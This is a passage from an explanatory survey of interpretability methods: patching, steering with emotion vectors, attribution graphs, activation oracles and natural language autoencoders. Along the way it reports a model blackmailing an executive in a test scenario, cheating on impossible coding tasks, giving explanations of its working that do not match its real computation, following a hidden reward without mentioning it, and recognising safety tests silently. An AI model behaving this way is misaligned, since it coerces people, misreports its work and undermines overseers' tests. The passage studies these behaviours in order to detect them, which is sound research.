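Different components' shares need not add up to 100%, so this result does not mean that the component is responsible for three-quarters of the output. If two heads can each supply "Paris" without the other, patching either one into the corrupted run restores the answer completely, while damaging either one in the clean run changes nothing. If the model needs both heads, the pattern reverses. Patching in both directions is therefore worthwhile, though more than one account of the mechanism may still fit the results.

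The pair of prompts also determines which components the experiment can identify. Components that represent the Eiffel Tower as a city landmark do the same for the Colosseum, so patching them has no effect, even if the output depends on them.

Early work on factual recall corrupted the prompt differently, by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used this method and concluded that models recall facts mainly in the middle feed-forward layers. Zhang and Nanda repeated the test on GPT-2 XL. With noise, they found a clear peak around layer 16. When they swapped in another subject, the peak was no longer prominent. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swapping. They suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms, and they recommend swapping the subject instead.

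Even when patching reliably locates information in a model, that location may be a poor guide to where to edit. Peter Hase and colleagues reported in 2023 that changing the weights of other layers could alter a fact just as well as changing the layers identified by patching. The two results are compatible because patching finds where information about the subject passes in a given run, whereas an edit succeeds wherever changing the weights can override that information. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit can succeed in many places. Sharkey and colleagues take results from interventions on single layers as a sign that whole layers are too coarse a unit, and researchers now use methods such as VPD to look for much smaller pieces of the weights to edit.

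### Estimating many patches at once

Each patch requires its own run, which becomes expensive when a model has hundreds of thousands of neurons or SAE latents to test. Attribution patching estimates all of the patches from two forward passes and one backward pass. For a component with activation $a$, the estimated gain in the logit difference (LD) is

$$(a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \times \frac{\partial\,\text{LD}}{\partial a}\bigg|_{\text{corrupted}}.$$

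The formula assumes that the gradient stays the same between the corrupted and clean activations. Suppose the component in the Eiffel Tower example has an activation that is 6 higher in the clean run, and the gradient in the corrupted run is 0.5. Attribution patching predicts a gain of 3, or 50% of the full effect, while the real patch gained 4.5, or 75%.

That error would arise if the slope rose steadily from 0.5 at the corrupted value to 1 at the clean value. The average slope would then be 0.75, and 0.75 × 6 gives the correct gain of 4.5. Integrated gradients, applied here to activations, would come close to 4.5 but require more computation. The estimate is worst when a component's slope is zero at the corrupted value, as when the component acts through a ReLU neuron just below its threshold, because the estimated effect is then zero however large the real effect is.

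Sharkey and colleagues say that such estimates work well in practice, but that a gradient is sometimes a poor approximation. A sensible procedure is to shortlist components using the estimates and then run real patches on them. This catches components whose effects were overestimated, but not those wrongly left off the list.

### Steering towards desperation

In its simplest form, steering is a single addition to the activation $h$:

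$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v,$$

where $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ the strength. Unlike patching, it does not need a second prompt that differs from the first in just the right way, so researchers can use it to study long and varied behaviour.

In Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding". They ran the stories back through the model and extracted one vector for each emotion from its activations. The vectors responded to more than emotional language. When a user reported having taken some Tylenol and asked for advice, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active as the researchers changed only the dose, raising it to a life-threatening level.

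The researchers also had the model choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping defraud elderly people. Vectors for pleasant emotions tended to be more active on the options it preferred. Adding one of these vectors while the model read an option made it favour that option more.

They then used a blackmail scenario like the one in the J-lens study, in which the model learns of an executive's affair. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail 22% of the time. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, by the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), reports that the rate went as high as 72% and as low as 0%. The released version rarely resorts to blackmail.

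Adding more of an emotion did not always increase its effect. A moderate amount of "anger" increased blackmail, but with a large amount the model exposed the affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage. In a separate test with impossible coding tasks, adding "desperate" made the model cheat more often, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. Reducing "calm" also increased cheating, but with outbursts in capital letters that made the change easier to notice from the text alone.

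Steering shows that these vectors can change what the model does. It is weaker evidence that desperation caused the blackmail in the runs without steering, because strong enough steering may produce a behaviour through an unusual mechanism. In an unsteered run, the "desperate" vector spiked as the model considered how little time it had left and decided on blackmail. This correlation is some evidence that the vector plays the same role in ordinary runs, since we would expect to see it if that were true.

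A separate doubt is whether the vectors represent concepts or only words. To show that they encode concepts, the researchers had forbidden the story writer to name the emotion or use synonyms. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tests this precaution on other stories, using word vectors that are the same in every context. Averaging the vectors of a story's words identified the right emotion, out of twelve, 41–51% of the time, compared with 8.3% for random guessing. Decoding an emotion from such stories is therefore not enough to show that a model represents it in any richer way than a dictionary of word associations, though this objection does not affect the steering results.

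Goldenberg and Gross accept that intervening on the vectors changes Claude's behaviour, but object to Anthropic's term "functional emotions". Fear in a person narrows attention, speeds up decisions and persists for a while, and they see no such reorganisation in Claude, only a change in what it writes.

### Which features will steer?

Features with almost the same label can have completely different effects. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), a collection of preliminary results, describes two transcoder features that both respond to the word "green" and make green-related output more likely. When the model was asked about the colour of grass, suppressing one feature changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other did nothing. The second feature feeds later features for colour codes in web pages. When the researchers asked for the code for green and suppressed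 that feature, the answer changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

The researchers asked whether a feature's connections to later features could predict its effect. They assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranked the candidates. A score of 0 would mean that it always ranked the right feature first, and random ordering would average 0.5.

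| Information about each feature | Average rank of the right one |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it favours | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its later connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual descriptions were barely better than chance, and the connections helped only modestly. With only ten groups, the exact figures are unreliable. The researchers also tried several "desperation" features on Claude Haiku 4.5, which normally recognises the blackmail scenario as a test and refuses to take part. The only feature that made it commit blackmail was also the only one whose connections suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it.

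### When a patch works for the wrong reason

An intervention can produce the predicted output through a mechanism the model does not normally use. This can happen because many interventions create activations outside the model's normal range. Suppose a model's normal activations, including (1, 0) and (0, 1), all lie within a circle of radius 1. Copying the first entry of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found such shifts in three common methods, including SAE reconstruction.

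Such a shift is harmless if later layers don't use it, but harmful if it activates a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates this with a network of three hidden neurons, to which we can assign example values. For an input $x$, neurons 1 and 3 both take the value $x$, and neuron 2 is always 0. The output is neuron 3 plus twice neuron 2, so it does not depend on neuron 1 and always equals $x$.

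If we now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, but only along the direction halfway between neurons 1 and 2, the hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output changes from 1 to 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch looks like a complete success, but neuron 1 never affects the output, and neuron 2 is 0 on every real input. The patch changed neuron 2 only because neuron 1 differs between the two inputs. One check is to drop the part of the direction that cannot affect the output, here neuron 1, and patch again. The effect then disappears, because neuron 2 is 0 for both inputs.

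Wu and colleagues disputed how often this happens in practice. Liu and Chen tested this in 2026 by planting hidden pathways in four language models of up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were silent on all the test prompts, and the researchers could switch them off to see which patches depended on them. They looked most closely at distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction until patching along it gives the output that a hypothesis predicts. On a task of choosing between "he" and "she", DAS relied mainly on the planted pathways in 81–100% of its successes, except where the pathways kept every neuron within its normal range. Measuring how far a patched state was from normal states did not reveal the problem, because on this task the patches that worked through a planted pathway tended to be closer to normal states than genuine patches were.

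In unmodified models, Liu and Chen held later neurons within their normal ranges and measured how much of each patch's effect survived. At most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on activity outside those ranges. This is reassuring about only one kind of error, because in the models with planted pathways the same test caught 80–94% of the false successes that drove single neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% of those in which only the combination of values was unusual. More worryingly, when the researchers barred DAS from the most obvious directions in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of its successes on subject–verb agreement depended on out-of-range activity.

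Grant and colleagues added a penalty for unnatural states when training DAS, which reduced the shifts and kept the same accuracy in a 7-billion-parameter model. Liu and Chen tried a similar penalty on GPT-2. For ordinary DAS on the pronoun task, the share of successes that relied on a planted pathway fell from nearly all to under 5%.

DAS can also exaggerate an effect without any dormant pathway. In many published results, patching one learned direction changes the output more than patching the whole state that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. Suppose the two inputs' states differ by (4, −2) and the output is the sum of both entries. Patching the whole state changes the output by 2, but patching only the first entry changes it by 4, because this leaves out the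 second entry's −2. A training objective that rewards larger effects will favor such directions.

On a film-review task in a small Qwen model, DAS found a direction that, when patched, had three times the effect of patching the whole state. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the effect of switching the whole input instead of maximising its own effect. Inside the network, ordinary DAS also found effects at some places where patching the whole state had no significant effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend patching the whole state at the same place for comparison, because that involves no learning.

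## How is a computation traced from prompt to answer?

Patching can show that a component affects an answer, but most computations pass through several components in turn. To explain a whole circuit, researchers must work out what each component does and what it passes to the next. The best-known circuit needs only two attention heads.

### Two heads that continue a pattern

If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, language models tend to predict "Sally" next. More generally, if token B followed token A earlier in the text, they tend to predict B after the next A. In two papers from 2021 and 2022, researchers at Anthropic traced this behaviour to what they called induction heads.

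To determine where to attend, a head scores the current position $i$ against each position $j$ up to that point:

$$\text{score}(i,j) = (W_Q h_i)\cdot(W_K h_j) = h_i^\top W_{QK}\, h_j.$$

The vector $W_Q h_i$ is called the query and $W_K h_j$ the key, and $W_{QK}$ combines the two matrices. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights. Separate matrices determine what the head copies from the positions it attends to. The circuit then works as follows:

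1. At "Sally", a previous-token head in an early layer attends one position back and adds the information "the previous token was Aunt" to the residual stream.
2. At the second "Aunt", an induction head in a later layer produces a query that matches keys containing "the previous token was Aunt". The "Sally" position therefore gets a high score.
3. The induction head copies "Sally" from there to the final position, which makes "Sally" more likely as the next token.

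Suppose there are ten positions, and the induction head's score is 5 at "Sally" and 0 everywhere else. "Sally" then gets $e^5/(e^5+9)$, or about 94%, of the attention. If we ablate the previous-token head, all ten scores are 0 and each position gets 10%. The induction head has not changed, but the information it needs is missing, so explaining the behaviour requires both heads.

### Building a model that is easier to trace

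For an arbitrary prompt to a large model, nobody knows in advance which components matter. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe Anthropic's method for finding out. They first build a replacement model, in which transcoders take the place of the MLPs. Each of their transcoder features reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

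$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream, $a^\ell$ holds the activations of the features that read from layer $\ell$, and $\hat y^\ell$ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets any value below a learned threshold to zero. Letting features write to many layers shortens the explanation. On a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country, ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features that each passed on the same information. The cross-layer version replaced the chain with features in the first layer.

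The replacement model is only a rough copy of the original. For an 18-layer research model, the largest replacement model predicted the same next token as the original half the time, on a test set that left out tokens the original predicted wrongly or very easily. Ameisen and colleagues therefore make a corrected copy for each prompt. They add back the difference between the real and predicted MLP outputs as uninterpreted error terms, and freeze the attention weights and the numbers that rescale the residual stream at their values from the original run. The corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

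Freezing these quantities makes the direct effect of one feature on another a simple multiplication. If feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and its connection to feature $t$ has strength $w_{s\to t}$, then

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}, \qquad \text{input to } t = \sum_s A_{s\to t}.$$

For instance, a feature with an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 adds 2 to the later feature's input. The attribution graph is a diagram of these contributions. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible next tokens, and each edge is weighted by its value of $A_{s\to t}$.

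Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They estimate each node's influence by adding up the strengths of all its paths to the answer, and keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. Then they label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

The error terms measure how much the graph leaves unexplained. Suppose a feature contributes 3 to an answer's score and an error term contributes 1, while a word in the prompt and another error term each contribute 2 to the feature. The share of influence that can be traced back to the prompt is then ¾ × ½, or 37.5%. Ameisen and colleagues call this the replacement score. Their completeness score gives partial credit by averaging the explained share of each node's inputs, weighted by the node's influence.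 Here it is (1 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.5)/1.75, or about 64%. In an example graph from the 18-layer model, before pruning, the replacement score was 61% and the completeness score was 80%.

### From Dallas to Sacramento

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features. In one example, the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or worked out the state first.

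The graph contained both routes. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". The "Dallas" features also connected directly to "Austin". To test the two-step route, the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features in the original model. The "Texas" features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When the researchers then suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from a similar question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

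### Choosing a rhyme in advance

In another test, Claude completed a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" by writing "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it wrote the second line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected it to look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model tended to end the line with "habit". Suppressing it at other positions had no effect. The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features helped produce "like", and suppressing them changed that part of the line to suit "habit". In 25 other poems, the researchers inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the planning stage, and the model ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time.

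"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" found features for planned words in only about half of the poems it examined. In the others, Claude may not have planned, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word.

### Two accounts of one sum

The graph for 36+59 shows two pathways in Claude, one that estimates the total and one that finds the last digit. Both include an intermediate step in which "lookup" features respond to particular combinations of inputs, such as 6 and 9 as last digits.

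There is a mathematical reason for this extra step. Suppose a single feature had to detect every pair of numbers that adds up to 5. Before the threshold, its input is a sum of one term for each number, so

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4).$$

If the feature is active for 1+4 and 2+3, both terms on the left are above the threshold. At least one term on the right must then be above it too, so the feature also wrongly responds to 1+3 or 2+4. The model therefore first needs features for narrower combinations, which later features can combine into a sum.

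Interventions mostly supported the two pathways. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the estimate stayed at about 92 but the last digit changed, so the model answered 98. That would fit the model adding 9+9 in place of 6+9, but suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, not the 92 that would fit 6+6.

In its explanation, Claude wrote that it had carried the 1. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process that gave it no description of the method. In a harder case, the user asked for five times the cosine of 23423 and suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, as if it had calculated it, but the graph showed that it had divided the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written working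 changed to match it.

### How often does tracing succeed?

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This estimate is informal and covers prompts they chose themselves, so it may not hold for ordinary use. Even in the successful cases, they believe they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Understanding the graph for a prompt of tens of words took a few hours of human work, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

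Some attempts to trace a computation fail because of the error terms. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, Claude refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The researchers could see the features for refusal but could not trace what had activated them. This limitation matters because unusual prompts are often the ones that most need explaining.

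The graphs also include only active features, but an answer may depend on a feature that stayed inactive. For example, Claude has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why Claude answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan, a researcher has to notice that these features are missing from the graph. Lindsey and colleagues found them by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

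### Why did the head look there?

Freezing the attention weights causes the most serious omission. Given the prompt about Aunt Sally, the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the prediction "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word rather than another, so it leaves out the induction circuit entirely. Similarly, the graph for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War shows the model copying the letter B from the option "1945", but not how the model identified the correct option.

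Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, found a way to fill in some of this. If the residual stream at each position is a sum of features, then a head's score is a sum over pairs of features. With activations $a_m$ and directions $v_m$ at the current position, and $b_n$ and $u_n$ at the other,

$$\text{score} = \sum_{m,n} a_m\, b_n\; v_m^\top W_{QK}\, u_n + \text{terms for biases and errors}.$$

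A large term identifies a pair of features that makes the head attend. In the Aunt Sally prompt, some heads first copied to the "Sally" position the information that the previous token was "Aunt". Other heads then attended from the second "Aunt" to "Sally", partly because it was a name and partly because it was the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers hid the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from 3–10% of the heads, Claude named generic aunts instead of Sally. For the multiple-choice question, heads attended to the option with "correct answer" features. Because of error terms, the researchers still couldn't trace much of how the model had produced those features.

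When researchers asked Claude whether a banana is yellow, certain attention heads responded directly to whether "banana" and "yellow" fit together, and others responded to a mismatch such as "banana" and "red". The researchers had expected Claude to recall the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question. The same heads helped to check whether 18+5=23, apparently without computing the sum first.

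For this version of the method, Kamath and colleagues used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream instead of transcoders, because following every possible route through the heads of several layers would take too much computation. As a result, the effects that pass through MLPs are no longer simple multiplications, and may hold only for inputs very close to the prompt.

A head's role on one prompt can also be a poor guide to its role on others. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) introduced a tool for examining heads across a wide range of text. One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku, previously studied for its part in measuring line width, had three unrelated functions. It linked line breaks, the pieces of long words, and the two tokens that make up a year. Its attention between year tokens was strong only for the years 1000 to 1986. Neither its attention patterns nor the feature pairs had revealed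 this limit.

Another head was an induction head that matched sounds instead of words. At "gleam", it attended to the line break after "dream" and copied the line break. Its attention scores depended on features for the shared vowel sound, but the copying step was the same as in ordinary induction.

Luger and colleagues could not fully describe a third head. In 98% of 185 made-up sentences that listed five cities, one of them foreign, as belonging to one country, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any correct one. They found the pattern much harder to recognise in ordinary text, and they think it is only part of what the head does. They also examine one pair of tokens at a time, which can miss cases where a head attends to one word only because a better match is absent. Researchers still have no equivalent of transcoder features for attention, since one head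 may do several jobs and one job may be spread over several heads. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced that Neuronpedia offers the tool for over 36,000 heads in 37 models, so more people can now look for examples.

### Other models and longer texts

Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe a joint effort by five organisations, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Goodfire, to replicate and extend circuit tracing. Researchers can check the method by applying it to a mechanism they have already worked out another way. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* did this for GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier work had shown that certain neurons make years after the starting date more likely and years before it less likely.

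Goodfire's transcoder had about 590,000 features. Goodfire used the graph to find relevant ones without the original study's laborious experiments, but the overall result was less clean. The feature that contributed most to the answer "18" was active before later dates in lists of years, even when one was in Roman numerals, but its measured effect was mainly to favour numbers above 60, almost regardless of the starting year. Another influential feature favoured small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Goodfire selected the features from a single prompt and suggests that combining several prompts might remove some of the distracting features.

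Researchers have since extended the method to other kinds of model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to Gemma-3-4b-it, which takes images as well as text, and *DifFRACT* (2026) applies it to image generators. The graphs for the generators show influence moving from the text-processing part of the model to the image-processing part as the picture forms.

Long texts are still hard to trace, so studies usually trace less. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses graphs to predict whether a model's code is correct, skips prompts longer than 550 characters. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces only selected tokens in a chain of thought and builds a graph for each sentence. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) covers a prompt, retrieved documents and an answer together by merging all the features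 at each token. The resulting graph is smaller and shows which tokens influenced which, but it no longer shows what the model represented at each token.

Language models can do some of the human work. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports that they usefully grouped and labelled features in tests on 15 graphs from one model. The grouping ignores where each feature occurs and how features influence one another, both of which human analysts often use. Larger models need larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training one with 5 million features for a 9-billion-parameter model would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a widely used AI chip.

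### Does the graph explain the right model?

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, which may reach the same answer as the original model in a different way. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, compare this to studying a laboratory animal to learn about another species, where the conclusion depends on a similarity that people often assume and seldom test. Matching outputs don't show that the two models work the same way, because the error terms make the corrected copy match the original on its prompt however badly the transcoder performs.

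The Copenhagen example is a plausible case of divergence. Ordinary transcoders showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other over several layers. Cross-layer transcoders can't show this because they collapse the repeated steps. If the original model does contain such a loop, the shorter graph is easier to read but misrepresents the mechanism.

Interventions on the original model answer part of the objection. Claude itself, not the replacement model, answered "Sacramento". If the "Texas" features had corresponded to nothing in Claude's computation, exchanging them for "California" features would probably not have produced the right capital. Šekrst and Geld accept such interventions as the best available standard, but note that the changed features still come from the transcoder, so the objection is "reduced and not removed".

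Some of the confirmations are also less informative than they look. With attention frozen, changing one feature almost certainly has the predicted direct effect on the next, because the prediction and the test use the same connection. Effects further along the chain and on the model's answer are more informative, but to produce them the researchers often had to push features well beyond their normal values, and they usually reported the layer range where the effect was largest.

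Broader tests suggest that the graphs are more reliable over short distances. Across 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in both models, the effects on the two models' states pointed in similar directions one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over later layers. A single link such as "Dallas" to "Texas" therefore deserves more confidence than a long chain that nobody has tested from end to end.

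Building the graph from the model's own neurons would avoid relying on a transcoder's features. Ameisen and colleagues found neurons harder to interpret and less effective for this purpose than transcoder features, but Arora and colleagues later found neurons just as sparse. A neuron graph that kept attention patterns frozen would still leave those patterns unexplained.

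## Can internal states be translated into plain language?

A J-lens readout is a list of single words, and an attribution graph can take hours to read. Some researchers have therefore trained language models as activation verbalizers, which take another model's activations as input and describe them in sentences. An activation oracle answers a researcher's questions about an activation, while a natural language autoencoder describes the activation without being given a question.

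### Asking an oracle

In 2024, Pan and colleagues trained models to answer questions about activations in narrow settings, such as what instructions a chatbot had received. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, aimed for a model that could answer any question. Their oracle starts as a copy of the target model. Its prompt contains a layer number, a placeholder token for each activation, and a question in plain English, such as whether a film review is positive. At an early layer, each activation $v$ is rescaled and added to the oracle's own state $h$ at the placeholder:

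$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

If $h$ has length 10 and $v$ is (3, 4), which has length 5, the oracle's state changes by (6, 8), which has length 10. The oracle can therefore take activations from different layers, or differences between two activations, without further adjustment.

The training data had about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about a chatbot's instructions, and others were yes-or-no questions made from seven existing classification datasets. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after the ones whose activations it received. This last task needs no labels, so examples can come from any text. Adding each kind of data generally improved results. Training an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model took only 10 hours on one H100 chip.

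The hardest tests involved models fine-tuned to keep a secret. The oracles were trained only on activations from the models before this fine-tuning. In one test, versions of Gemma 2 9B gave hints about a secret word, such as "moon", but never stated it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used internals. In another, where a Llama model secretly followed coded instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method that used internals scored 52%. However, on one of the three secret-keeping tests, the oracle did worse than having the model complete a user's message that began "The secret is". Karvonen and colleagues also warn that oracles often guess wrongly, and answer even when they have little information, because their training did not teach them to express uncertainty.

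### Reading the state or the prompt?

An oracle can answer correctly without revealing anything about the target's computation, because it may recover the prompt from the activations and then answer from its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility on earlier verbalizers in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, using questions such as which currency a country uses. A trained verbalizer based on Llama 3.1 8B got 64% right, and so did the ordinary Llama model when given the prompt and the question but no activations. The researchers then trained another model to reconstruct the prompt from the activations. When Llama answered from the reconstructed text, it matched or beat the verbalizer on four of six kinds of fact.

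A fairer test needs a target that has learned facts the verbalizer has not, so Li and colleagues trained targets on biographies of invented people. The verbalizer gave the right country of origin 72% of the time when people's traits fitted common associations with their names, 3% of the time when the traits were shuffled, and never when both the names and the traits were made up. In the reverse experiment, a verbalizer that had learned the made-up facts named people's favourite foods correctly 45% of the time from the activations of a target that had never learned them.

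Karvonen and colleagues ran a version of the shuffled test. Their oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for untrained oracles, and the oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku was right 35% of the time. These scores are low, but the target models' own knowledge was fragile, since they answered over 80% of open-ended questions about the people correctly but were close to chance on yes-or-no versions. The secret words are better evidence that oracles can go beyond the prompt, because the prompt did not contain them. Even so, *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists recovery of the surrounding text as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate.

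### Describing a state well enough to rebuild it

Oracles learn mainly from questions whose answers researchers already know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic avoided the need for known answers in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026) by scoring each description on how well a second model can rebuild the activation from it.

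A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both made from copies of the target model. The verbalizer reads a fixed prompt in which the activation replaces one token's embedding, and writes four or five short passages about it. The reconstructor has only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It reads the passages and converts its own final state into an estimate of the original activation. Training works as follows:

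1. Run the target model on ordinary text and record activations $h$ from one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through. Rescale each activation to length 1.
2. Give both parts a supervised warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads each text up to the recorded token and guesses which features a model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the guesses.
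3. Have the verbalizer write new descriptions $z$, and use reinforcement learning to make the descriptions with higher rewards more likely. If $\hat h(z)$ is the reconstructor's estimate, the basic reward is
$$r(h,z) = -\lVert h - \hat h(z) \rVert^2.$$
4. Meanwhile, train the reconstructor on the same descriptions to reduce its error.

Nothing in this reward requires readable text. In some early runs without a warm start, the descriptions became garbled even as the reconstructions improved. The developers therefore start with readable summaries and penalise the verbalizer for moving too far from them. In simplified form, it maximises

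$$\text{average of } r(h,z) \;-\; \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{start}}).$$

Here $\pi$ stands for the verbalizer's current next-token probabilities and $\pi_{\text{start}}$ for its probabilities after the warm start. The KL divergence between them is zero when they are the same and grows as they become more different, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The text could still contain a private code that only the reconstructor can read. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their passages and translated them into French. Each change reduced reconstruction accuracy only slightly, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

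They measure that accuracy by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h - \hat h(z) \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and full training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

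The descriptions also became more informative during training, though sometimes only slightly. On one set of classification questions, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model with access to the original text would probably do well on all these tests. The tests are therefore useful for comparing NLAs, but they do not show what a verbalizer adds to the prompt, which was Li and colleagues' question.

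### Changing "rabbit" to "mouse"

A stronger test is to edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reused the couplet about the carrot and the starving rabbit, this time with Opus 4.6. At the end of the first line, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and used the reconstructor to turn both descriptions into activations. They then steered the model at the line break with the difference, $\hat h(z_{\text{edited}}) - \hat h(z_{\text{original}})$.

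At a high enough strength, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common choices. The method worked only about half the time, and some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole state with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an NLA at the layer where earlier work had located the planning. The part of the plan that matters in Opus 4.6 may be at another layer or spread over several tokens.

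The edit might also have worked by making the word "mouse" more likely. In another experiment, the edit could not make the answer more likely so directly. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed descriptions of rewards into descriptions of penalties and steered the model with the difference, the model gave odd numbers more often than after steering with a random vector. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

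### Does Claude notice tests without saying so?

Anthropic has used NLAs in audits of Claude before release. One of these audits helped explain why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Auditors can also use NLAs to look for signs that a model recognises a safety test but does not mention it. Such a model may behave better in the test than it would in real use.

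For each transcript, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA at 50 random tokens of Opus 4.6's responses. A second model then checked the descriptions for references to a test. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if any of its 50 descriptions contained such a reference. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions during coding, 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark, and below 1% for real conversations on Claude.ai. In the destructive-actions test, Claude never wrote that it suspected a test.

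Since nobody can observe directly whether the model suspects a test, the researchers changed conditions that should affect its suspicion:

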